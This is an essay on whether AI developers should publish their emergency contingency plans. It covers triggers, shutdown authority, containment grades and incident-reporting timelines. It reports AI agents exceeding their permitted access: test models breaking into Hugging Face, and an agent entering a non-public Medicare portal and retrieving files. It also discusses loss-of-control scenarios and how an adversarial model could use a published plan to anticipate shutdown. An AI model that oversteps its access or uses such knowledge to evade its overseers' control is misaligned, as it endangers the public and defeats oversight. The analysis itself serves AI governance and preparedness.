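# Should AI developers publish their catastrophe contingency plans or keep them secret?

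## What a catastrophe contingency plan contains and who could see it

An AI developer's catastrophe contingency plan sets out who decides, what the company shuts down and whom it tells if one of its systems causes a disaster or seems about to. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, keep most of this planning private, and whether they should publish it is disputed. Events in 2026 have made the question urgent. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. The executives in the article thought the most likely event was a cyberattack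 that cuts people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. The same month, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

Researchers had sketched such plans some years earlier. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapted incident-response methods from cybersecurity to dangerous models that customers are already using. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined the US government's role and divided preparedness into detecting a threat, escalating it (passing the warning to people with more authority) and responding. It recommended that the government write plans for particular scenarios and test them in regular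 drills. The plans would include "triggers" for activating them, simple flowcharts, and contact details for officials at AI companies, computing providers and security agencies.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND examined loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' published policies. They asked developers for well-defined escalation protocols, regular exercises to test them, and rapid, flexible containment measures. They also asked governments to consider mandatory incident reporting and to give developers' employees a protected way to raise the alarm.

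### The parts of a plan, in order of use

A **trigger** is the observation or threshold that puts a step of the plan into effect. It can come from inside or outside the company. In an imaginary case described by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, "Company A" loosens the hourly limit on use of its model. Its security team then learns from the press that political groups are using agents built on the model to destabilise a small country's government. Other agents are found stealing computer-chip secrets.

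Triggers can also be graded, so that a small anomaly does not call for the same response as a disaster. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a severity scale that runs up to level 5, at which control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work. Vague triggers have already delayed responses. A team at OpenAI noticed warning signs in late May 2026, and the company has since concluded that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

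A contingency plan needs a decision-maker with the authority to act on the trigger and a deputy who holds that authority when the decision-maker is unavailable. At Company A, the head of the security team takes the matter to the chief information security officer and calls an emergency meeting, and a playbook for this kind of misuse is already written. OpenAI says it is clarifying its rules, including who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

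A plan has to specify which steps wait for a human decision, because some may leave no time for a meeting. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental loss of control, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can supervise, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system intentionally undermines human control. For accidents, it recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs built in advance and easy to reset, like the halts on a stock exchange. Against an adversary that adapts, it recommends measures that people authorise deliberately, step by step, and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

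**Graded actions.** There is no red button that turns off an advanced AI system, because such systems run across many machines, as Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, points out. What a developer has is a range of restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds:

- limits on how often customers can use the model, which slow it down
- restrictions on features, such as filtering its outputs
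- blocks on particular users or groups
- bans on particular uses, such as high-stakes ones
- shutdown, which can go as far as destroying the model

A developer can combine these, and can also withdraw a model's permission to use outside tools without shutting it down. Some products already allow more selective stops. Scribner describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company's account. Milder options are useful partly because staff who can only choose between doing nothing and cutting off every customer may wait too long. O'Brien and colleagues want such options available so that companies will act as a precaution. Company A reinstates its hourly limit and leaves the model running.

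Planning cannot remove some of these tools' limits. They work only while the developer controls access to the model. Once anyone can download the model's weights, the files that hold what it has learned, the restrictions are largely unenforceable. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may also fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. No company has the authority to shut down networks or power supplies, the upper steps of Gruetzemacher's scheme.

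**Warnings to government and other companies.** Company A informs the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Rivals need the warning because their own models may well have the same fault. Officials can still fail to act on a warning. Wasil and colleagues describe a junior official who receives an alarming report and does not know where to send it, and a senior one who lacks the background to see why it matters. As of October 2026, the government was still building a process for developers to flag incidents, and the White House task force had just put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing it.

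**Care for customers.** For a hospital or power company that relies on a model, the shutdown may do more harm than the fault. Company A exempts safety-critical customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services, from a shutdown, and discusses substitute systems with those it missed. This work has to start long before the emergency, because a customer cannot arrange a fallback in the hour after the model stops.

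**Public statements.** Somebody has to speak for the company, often before anyone knows the cause of the catastrophe. A plan can settle who speaks, how soon, and how they will correct an early mistake.

**Preservation of evidence.** Investigators will need the logs, the instructions the model received and a copy of the model. This conflicts with the urge to delete everything. If a company destroys the model, the most drastic action on O'Brien and colleagues' list, nobody can study it afterwards.

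**Conditions for restarting.** Gruetzemacher argues that responders must remove the threat before they relax containment, or they will be back where they started. That may mean disabling one faulty mechanism after an accident, or hunting for hidden copies of an adversarial system. Company A lifts the limit only after several months, once it has identified the culprits and restricted them further. In a real case, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident and the cyber capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model by pausing one kind of training for two weeks, putting its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and keeping many research workloads stopped until they could meet a tougher security standard.

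### Plans that are easy to confuse with it

Much of what developers have published about safety covers how they try to prevent a catastrophe rather than how they would respond to one. A safety framework, for example, is a developer's policy on testing models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards before harm occurs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) compares these policies with China's national emergency system and finds that they closely match its proactive phases, the work done before an emergency. A framework may include a contingency plan, but a developer can publish its whole framework without revealing how it would respond to a catastrophe.

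A security plan protects buildings and model files. It covers, for example, who may enter the data centre and how the company watches for dishonest employees. It is in force every day, whereas a contingency plan is used only after a trigger. The two depend on each other. Wasil and colleagues treat the protection of model weights as a prerequisite for many kinds of emergency response, because nobody can recall weights once a thief has copied them.

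Companies also plan for political backlash, which was the main subject of the private exercises that Curi reported in October. Executives expect a fight over blame, and their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress and shaping the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. A company could be thoroughly prepared for that fight without knowing who is allowed to switch the model off.

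### How much to reveal, and to whom

"Publish it" and "keep it secret" sound like the only two answers, but each of them settles two separate matters at once. One is how much of the plan to reveal. Take the single step of warning the government, with invented details:

| How much the company reveals | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| That a plan exists | "We have an emergency plan." |
| Its commitments | "We will warn the government of a serious incident within one hour." |
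| Its procedures | "The duty manager phones before the company makes any public statement." |
| Its exact triggers | "The hour starts when an alarm of severity 4 has stood for 20 minutes." |
| Its access details | The number to call, and the code word that proves the caller is genuine |

A company does not have to follow this table's order when it discloses its plan. In a single post, OpenAI disclosed that it has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and gave the exact figure of 30 minutes, but it did not name the people who decide.

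The narrowest audience for a plan is the company's own staff, either the emergency team alone or all employees. The company could also show it to auditors. Wasil and colleagues proposed that the government place auditors inside AI companies, with privileged access to security information, modeled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Regulators could hold a copy without working on the premises. Rival companies could see the parts that call for joint action. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a standard approach across the industry, which would be hard to build if no company knew how the others respond. The widest audience is the public, which includes customers, journalists, foreign governments, and criminals, and any future AI model trained on public text could also learn from a published plan.

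A company can publish some parts of its plan and restrict access to others. It might release a public outline and put the rest in a confidential annex for named bodies such as a regulator, or it might release the plan itself with certain passages redacted.

### A six-line plan

Suppose that an imaginary developer, Larkfield, has a plan that fits on a card:

1. This plan starts when an alarm of severity 4 or 5 has stood for 20 minutes and the duty engineer has not shown it to be false.
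2. The head of safety decides what to do. If she does not answer within 10 minutes, the head of security decides. Neither needs the chief executive's consent.
3. Slow the model to a tenth of its normal speed, withdraw its access to outside tools, and suspend the users involved. If the alarm still stands after two hours, shut the model down everywhere.
4. Within one hour, phone the government duty desk and the security teams of four other developers. Numbers and code words are in the safe.
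5. Move hospitals and emergency services to the previous model before any shutdown. Publish a statement within six hours.
6. Copy all records to separate storage before deleting anything. Restart only when the cause is gone and both the head of safety and an outside reviewer have signed.

Line 1 shows that Larkfield grades its alarms and treats an unresolved doubt as an emergency. More revealingly, the figures show that an alarm of severity 3 does not start the plan and that even a severe alarm can last 20 minutes before anyone has to act.

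Line 2 gives the safety staff the power to stop the model. An employee who read it would know whom to call in an emergency, and a journalist who read it could ask after an incident whether the chief executive had interfered. The line gives only job titles, but anyone who looked up who holds those two jobs would know which two people to distract or impersonate.

A customer who reads line 3 can work out that the service will slow first, then the tools will stop, and only later will the model become unavailable. Someone misusing the model learns the same sequence, including that two hours may pass before a full shutdown.

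Officials who read line 4 learn to expect a call and roughly when. The industry learns that Larkfield has chosen four companies to warn, so a company that has heard nothing from Larkfield can guess that it is not one of them. Readers also learn that code words exist and where Larkfield keeps them, but not what they are.

A hospital that reads line 5 learns that it should test the previous model now, before anything goes wrong, while an airline learns that it has no such fallback. Both can also infer that Larkfield keeps an older model ready to run and trusts it in an emergency that has disabled the newer one.

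Investigators can learn from line 6 that records will be preserved, and a regulator can learn that Larkfield cannot restart without an outside reviewer's approval. Neither can tell from it who the reviewer is, who pays the reviewer, or what evidence the reviewer would accept that the cause is gone.

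## What AI developers have disclosed about their emergency plans

No frontier developer has published anything as complete as Larkfield's card. In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, which grades developers on their published safety practices, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Digital Matters' *An AI Containment Plan Is Held to a Lower Bar* (2026) reports that Guidelight found no usable account of how any of them would contain a model that had escaped the developer's control. Guidelight's chief scientist, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, said he "was surprised by how little the AI companies have said" about handling such an escape.

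### The Guidelight assessment

Guidelight scored each company from 0 (not implemented) to 5 (fully implemented) on six practices: logging, the effectiveness of monitoring, gated actions, circuit breaking, third-party review and a containment plan. Scott writes in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that a containment plan has to specify what the company cuts off when a model starts acting against it, and when the model goes fully offline. By this description, a containment plan is narrower than a contingency plan. It covers a model that acts against its developer, but not necessarily a criminal using a model that follows instructions, or a hospital that needs a substitute when the model stops.

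| Company | Overall grade (average score) | Containment plan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.50) | Among the two lowest |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.50) | Highest, at 3 out of 5 |
| Google | D+ (1.50) | In between |
| xAI | D- (0.83) | In between |
| Meta | F (0.67) | Among the two lowest |

OpenAI ranked first on containment, mostly because it had paused some of its work after the Hugging Face break-in and described the steps it took. Its lead owes a good deal to chance, since a company that has had no public emergency has had less occasion to explain how it responds to one. Guidelight found no evidence of any plan at Meta. It criticized Anthropic's August risk report for not mentioning limits on deployment as a response to a misalignment incident, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

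Digital Matters points out that much of the news coverage presented the containment scores as the overall result. This made Anthropic appear near the bottom of the ranking, although it is tied for first with OpenAI. The overall scores look like simple averages of the six practice scores. If they are, Anthropic did better than OpenAI on the other five practices combined, but its published account of what it would do if those practices failed was still one of the two weakest.

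Guidelight looked only at public material, and several companies said they have undisclosed measures. A low score is therefore evidence that a company has published little, but only weak evidence that it has prepared little. Scott says that any developer without a public plan is, in Adler's phrase, "winging it in response to this much faster adversary." That may be true of some of the five, but the scores cannot show which, because a company with a detailed, well-rehearsed private plan would receive the same mark as one with no plan.

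Digital Matters compares AI developers with ordinary technology suppliers, but this comparison has a similar weakness, because it is a good argument for checking developers' plans and a weaker one for publishing them. Hosting and payment companies work under incident-response rules that set fixed deadlines and require annual tests, and AI developers publish nothing that would satisfy those rules. But the rules mainly require a supplier to have a working plan and prove it to an assessor or a customer, and generally don't require the supplier to put the plan on its website.

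### What the safety frameworks add

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more have since joined them. METR lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. The policies in METR's original comparison all relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

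A capability threshold differs from an emergency trigger, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose Larkfield's framework requires tighter security for any model that can find serious flaws in banking software. Engineers can test for that ability over several weeks and add the security before release. But the threshold doesn't help anyone decide, at short notice, whether to cut off a released model that is already inside a bank's systems. Somani and colleagues found this gap in the published frameworks.

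The commitments that do appear are often too loose to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. According to the study, low scores may be natural for a young field measured against industries with decades of practice, but higher scores are already feasible.

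Its criticism of vagueness matters more here than the percentages. Readers of these frameworks have difficulty predicting what a company will decide, judging whether its planned response is adequate, or checking afterwards whether it kept its word. Those are also the main things outsiders would want to do with a published contingency plan, so a plan written just as vaguely could tell the public little.

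The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies more broadly. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of the six domains. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic's grade was a C+, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth.

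Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Together with its containment score a month later, this grade suggests that a company can be fairly open in general and still say very little about emergencies. All nine companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers work to prevent loss of control. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F.

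The institute's reviewers also found that all four of the top-ranked companies had weakened or dropped promises to halt development regardless of what their rivals did, eWeek reports. This is probably the index's most important finding about contingency plans, because such a promise is one of the few parts of a framework from which the public can learn what a company will stop and under what conditions. Axios interprets the retreat as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

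### Preparations that stay private

Some preparation exists out of public view. In *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), the Future of Life Institute reports that it found no public control plan for several companies. However, one company that had disclosed no formal plan told the institute in a survey that it maintains emergency response measures, including several mechanisms for containing safety incidents quickly. This is the company's own description, so it does not establish that the mechanisms would work, but it does show why the lack of a public plan is not proof that a company has made no preparations.

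OpenAI told Curi that it runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. The description fits a tabletop exercise, in which the people responsible talk through an imagined emergency. OpenAI did not say who takes part, whether anyone practises an actual shutdown, or what it has changed as a result. Anthropic declined to comment.

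Most public information about the industry's scenarios comes from Curi's reporting, and most of it is about politics. The planners consider disasters that start when a swarm of AI agents breaks out of a company's internal testing environment, or when an outsider finds an unexpected use for a model that is already available. They then work through the reaction in Washington. They assume that Democrats, strengthened by the November elections, will move fast to shut AI down. They expect this to be difficult because Congress may not understand the technology well enough, the economy depends heavily on building AI infrastructure, and anyone can already download open-weight models capable of causing harm.

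These are reasonable considerations for a company. The last is also a technical limit on any emergency plan, because a developer that shuts down its own model does nothing about copies of someone else's. A recent attack on South Korean financial organisations illustrates this. The attacker allegedly used Chinese-developed models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, and asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. Anthropic could have cut off the help with selling the data, but that would not have stopped the theft.

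Curi's account contains almost nothing about who would stop a model or how. The companies may have neglected this operational planning, or it may equally be happening in security teams, which talk to reporters less than policy staff do. The companies could settle the question with fairly little effort by disclosing whether they hold emergency exercises, how often, and whether the people with the authority to stop a system take part.

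### What companies have done in public

A company's conduct in a real emergency is better evidence than a survey answer, and OpenAI has provided the most evidence of this kind. In the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, it suspended reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. The pause covered models that it intended to release. Scott adds that OpenAI had rated the cybersecurity risk of its Astra model as "critical". Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said that the company was still "very far from everything running back to normal."

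The pause shows that somebody at OpenAI has the authority to stop expensive work and keep it stopped. It shows less about how quickly the company could cut off a model during a break-in, because OpenAI suspended training afterward. Stopping a training run also does not by itself restrict models that customers are already using. OpenAI publicly drew a lesson from the episode when it asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a state AI safety law it had opposed a year earlier, by adding monitoring of models during training. Digital Matters suggests that the company may have understood its own failure correctly, or may want to shape the rule before someone less friendly writes it.

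Scott contrasts OpenAI's pause with a much smaller matter at Anthropic. The company's rules forbid explicit content, but its Claude Opus 4.6 model produced it in response to ten out of ten direct requests. A researcher reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults, but received only automated replies, and the model stayed in service. Explicit text is far from a catastrophe, and leaving the model in service may have been the right decision. The automated replies are more worrying, because a company might first learn of a serious problem from an outsider's report.

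In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it was a precaution and did not test the company's emergency response.

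Both companies paused valuable work within months of the finding that they had weakened their promises to pause. This counts against the view that a company will pause only if a published commitment binds it. But customers, officials and rivals could not have used the weakened commitments to predict when either pause would start, how long it would last, or what would end it.

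## The case for publishing the plans

The public learned of the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic when the companies chose to announce them. Advocates of openness think outsiders should know beforehand what would make a company stop, whom it would warn and how quickly. Five arguments support publishing contingency plans, though advocates have mostly made them about related subjects, such as incident reports and research, and some apply to emergency plans better than others.

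### People at risk are entitled to know

A contingency plan determines who bears the harm when something goes wrong. Under Larkfield's card, hospitals switch to the previous model and airlines have to make their own arrangements. The people affected by such choices never agreed to the risk, and most of them cannot avoid it. Even someone who never uses a chatbot can lose power in an outage that an AI agent causes. If people are entitled to know how a company will handle a danger it imposes on them, the company owes them its plan, even if reading it would make nobody safer.

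Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, appealed to a right of this kind in September 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. "I think people have a right to know," he told reporters (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He was explaining his government's decision to release the facts, not asking companies to publish their emergency plans, and he said anything touching on national security would stay confidential. Two weeks later Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company wanted "democratic societies" to have a say in how the technology develops (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026), though he wasn't asking companies to publish their plans either.

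This argument supports publishing the full plan only if the public's right to know covers the response as well as the danger. That is easiest to accept for the parts of a plan that affect people directly, such as who gets a warning and who loses service. It is harder to see why the public has a right to know that an alarm must stay active for 20 minutes before anyone acts.

### A published promise is harder to drop

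The promises in a contingency plan become hard to keep when they matter, because a company that pauses training loses time to its rivals, and one that reports a break-in draws attention from regulators and lawyers. A company can break a private promise without anyone outside noticing. Publishing the promise lets customers, journalists and legislators compare it with what the company did and punish it for any breach. A company that expects this is more likely to keep its word.

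The four companies that weakened their promises to halt development had made them in public, so publication revealed the change but didn't prevent it. A published promise can do more than that only if it is precise enough to break, outsiders can learn the relevant facts, and somebody is willing to penalize the company for breaking it. OpenAI's handling of a break-in in Australia shows how important the first two conditions are.

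### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that one of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the figures and got into the non-public side of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

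In November, the government released to parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show who knew what and when. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, during a review that followed the Hugging Face break-in |
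| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and report it to the national cybersecurity agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it sent the notice was also unacceptable. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the situation "fundamentally unacceptable", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and asked whether OpenAI had committed a crime.

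Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI explained it had wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), and Kwon told the inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

Suppose OpenAI had published one sentence that spring: "We will tell any organisation that our models have entered without permission within three days of finding out." Counting from 12 August, the notice would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before it arrived. Albanese could then have said that OpenAI had missed its own deadline by 26 days, instead of only that it had been too slow. OpenAI could not have justified the delay by pointing to its unfinished investigation, because the deadline would have applied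 whether or not the investigation was finished.

That sentence would still have left OpenAI a lot of discretion. It would not have covered the 55 days or so before the company noticed the break-in, which would have required a separate promise about how soon it reviews what its models have done. An email to a public inbox would arguably have met it, even if the email was inaccurate. OpenAI's message of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Outsiders also can't check whether a company met a deadline that runs from discovery unless they know when discovery happened. OpenAI said "mid-August" in its apology, and the date of 12 August became public only with the documents in November.

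Six days after it sent the email, OpenAI published a rule with deadlines, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, under which it tracks and discloses cases of its models behaving in unintended ways. It will report a case publicly within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer.

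The Medicare breach involved a third party, so it would probably have gone on the slow track. The framework's deadlines also apply to telling the public, not the victim. OpenAI could therefore have fully complied with its new rule and still emailed Services Australia on 10 September. None of the six incident reports it released with the framework covered the Medicare breach.

Australian officials got firmer commitments by asking for them in public. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and give them regular updates. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Either company would now find it awkward to take a month to report a breach, although neither statement is a contingency plan.

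The Australian government intends to rely on more than embarrassment to get companies to report incidents. In November it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. That rule will need a specific deadline to be enforceable. OpenAI has said that it would support mandatory reporting.

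### Others can prepare only for what they expect

Hospitals, banks, power companies and governments can reduce the harm from the sudden shutdown of an AI model if they have a substitute ready and know who will call them. Preparing this takes time and money, and managers will not spend either on an event they have no reason to expect. A developer that would shut its model down in an emergency should therefore tell the people who depend on the model that this could happen and roughly how much notice they would get.

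The Medicare case involved a warning rather than a shutdown, but it shows what happens when the recipient isn't expecting one. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning. Services Australia's cybersecurity staff found it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later, during their daily check of the inbox. The agency's security operations centre works around the clock, so staff there could have started that night if the message had reached them.

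If OpenAI had published whom it would contact and how, someone in Canberra could have written back months earlier with a better address. Officials also spent part of September worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. With a published timetable, they would have known how long they had. But some of the delay was the government's own fault. Whether or not developers publish their plans, a government should check its security inbox more than once a day, and news of a confirmed break-in should reach the prime minister's office in less than four days.

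O'Brien and colleagues' Company A handles some of this privately, by agreeing exemptions with safety-critical customers in advance. Publishing the plan would also reach organisations the developer doesn't know about. For example, a hospital might buy scheduling software from a supplier that uses Larkfield's model, so the hospital wouldn't be on Larkfield's customer list. Publication helps the hospital only if it reads the plan and acts on it, and if Larkfield follows the plan closely enough for the hospital's preparations to fit the emergency.

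### Outsiders find mistakes

The people who write a plan tend to share assumptions about how the company works, so they have trouble seeing mistakes that follow from those assumptions. Outsiders bring different knowledge, so if enough of them read the plan and the company corrects the mistakes they find, the plan should improve before anyone has to use it.

Larkfield's card has at least two faults that an outsider might spot. A hospital engineer would know whether her systems can switch to another model in the two hours before a full shutdown. If they need a day, Larkfield will have to either delay the shutdown or cut the hospital off. The card also puts the emergency phone numbers and code words in the safe, and a night-shift worker would ask whether anyone on duty at three in the morning can open it.

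Neither reader needs to know anything about AI, but both need to see the actual procedures, because a public outline reading "we will protect critical customers and promptly inform the government" would hide both faults. This argument requires publishing more detail than the others do. It also holds only if competent strangers read the plan and report its faults before anyone exploits them.

### Companies can copy good plans and trust each other to stop

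A small developer could save months by starting from a larger company's published plan, and common wording would make it easier for several companies to act together. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, gave a similar reason for the company's disclosure framework. Fried and Sabin report that no industry-wide standard existed and that Chen hoped OpenAI's framework would "inform shared standards and regulations". Copying also spreads mistakes, so it helps only if the copied plans are sound.

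Publication might also reassure rivals. A company may be willing to stop in an emergency but afraid that its competitors will use the time to overtake it. It has less reason to worry if they have published plans to stop too.

Whether this works depends on what the company wants. Suppose that two companies face the same alarm, and that one of them values the possible outcomes as follows, on an invented scale:

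- 4 if both companies stop
- 3 if it carries on while its rival stops
- 2 if both carry on
- 1 if it stops alone

Let *p* be the company's estimate of the chance that the rival will stop. On average, stopping is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and carrying on is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Stopping is better whenever *p* is more than one half, so a published plan that raised the company's estimate from 0.4 to 0.7 would change its decision.

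If the value of carrying on alone rises from 3 to 5, carrying on is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is 1 more than stopping, whatever the rival does. A company that read its rival's plan would only confirm that it could gain a lead. The argument therefore holds for companies that fear a catastrophe more than they want to get ahead, and only if they believe what their rivals publish.

The companies that dropped their promises to halt whatever their competitors did evidently care what competitors do. Wanting to win would explain this as well as wanting reassurance would.

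### Which arguments need the whole public

A developer could satisfy much of this case without putting its plan on a website.

| Reason to publish | Smallest audience that might be enough | What a private showing could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement to know | Everyone at risk | The entitlement itself, unless people accept a regulator reading on their behalf |
| Promises that outsiders can check | A regulator that can demand records and impose penalties | Public pressure if the regulator is weak or slow |
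| Time to prepare | Governments and organisations that rely on the model | Organisations that rely on it without the developer's knowledge |
| Finding mistakes | A varied group of reviewers | The fault that only an uninvited reader would recognise |
| Copying and reassurance | Other frontier developers | New companies, and rivals abroad that nobody included |

A regulator could hold a company to its promises better than the public can. For example, it could have demanded the date on which OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach, which outsiders had to wait to learn. But the argument that the public is entitled to see the plans is the hardest to reconcile with showing them only to a restricted audience. Helping people prepare also requires at least a public summary, because nobody has a full list of who depends on a model.

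### Total research transparency

The most demanding version of the case for openness calls for access for everyone, not just a few chosen readers. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, defends a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Under the project's Plan A, the United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly, so that each could take its time over safety without fearing that the other would race ahead. Roughly speaking, anyone could see whatever AI researchers can see and run any experiment they can run. Model weights, customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay protected.

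The essay, written by someone who works at METR, bases much of its argument on METR's experience of examining AI companies from outside. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each question had to relate obviously to the risk that a model would act against its developer's intentions. METR could ask about dangers it had already thought of, but could not make open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. The companies could also redact what they had shared, and for months only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all of it. When more colleagues gained access, they raised many considerations that the small group had missed.

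One writer argues that outsiders should not have to say in advance which information will matter, because in a field this young nobody knows. A friend of the writer's compared requesting information this way to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. Openness would also make rules easier to enforce. Researchers at rival companies have the expertise and motive to notice when a developer breaks the spirit of a vague principle, and they could object at once.

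The essay is about research and does not discuss contingency plans, but its account of METR's work is relevant to them. An auditor who sees only the passages a company selects may never think to ask who can open the safe. The proposal would make public any procedure that any researcher can look up, but it might not expose every part of a plan. Emergency phone numbers and code words could be part of the small amount of sensitive information that the project would protect.

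The writer calls total transparency "a very tall order" because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable secrets, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. The writer expects to have to settle for a more limited system built on third-party audits, and especially favors assessors who work inside the companies. But the writer thinks anything less than full openness would make it harder to know whether these systems deserve trust.

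## The case for keeping the plans secret

Even fully transparent developers would probably keep emergency phone numbers private. Developers withhold far more than that, but hardly anyone has argued in print that they should, so most of the case for secrecy is inferred from how companies behave. That evidence is ambiguous, because a company that stays silent about its plan may be protecting the public, protecting itself, or hiding that it has no plan.

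The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, makes the clearest published case for secrecy. It opposed an earlier version of SB 53, California's AI safety law, that would have required large developers to post a detailed safety protocol on their websites, including what they would do if a model posed a catastrophic risk. The group warned that this "risks creating a roadmap for bad actors to exploit". It gave no example of anyone exploiting such a document, but its warning applies more strongly to plans for responding to an attack that is under way than to the prevention measures that made up much of the protocol.

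### Attackers and AI systems as readers

Someone who knows a plan's triggers can try to stay below them or set them off on purpose. If a convincing false alarm would make Larkfield shut its model down for everyone, a criminal could use one to disrupt an airline that depends on the model, without breaking into the airline's own systems. A published list of contacts would also give the criminal phone lines to jam. How much publishing the plan helps attackers depends on what they could learn without it, for example by testing the service or bribing an employee.

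The AI system that the plan is meant to stop might also read it. If a model acts against its developer, it could know from the plan who decides, how long they will wait and which older model will replace it. A company can change a phone number after a leak, but it can't easily remove a document from models already trained on it, including other companies' models.

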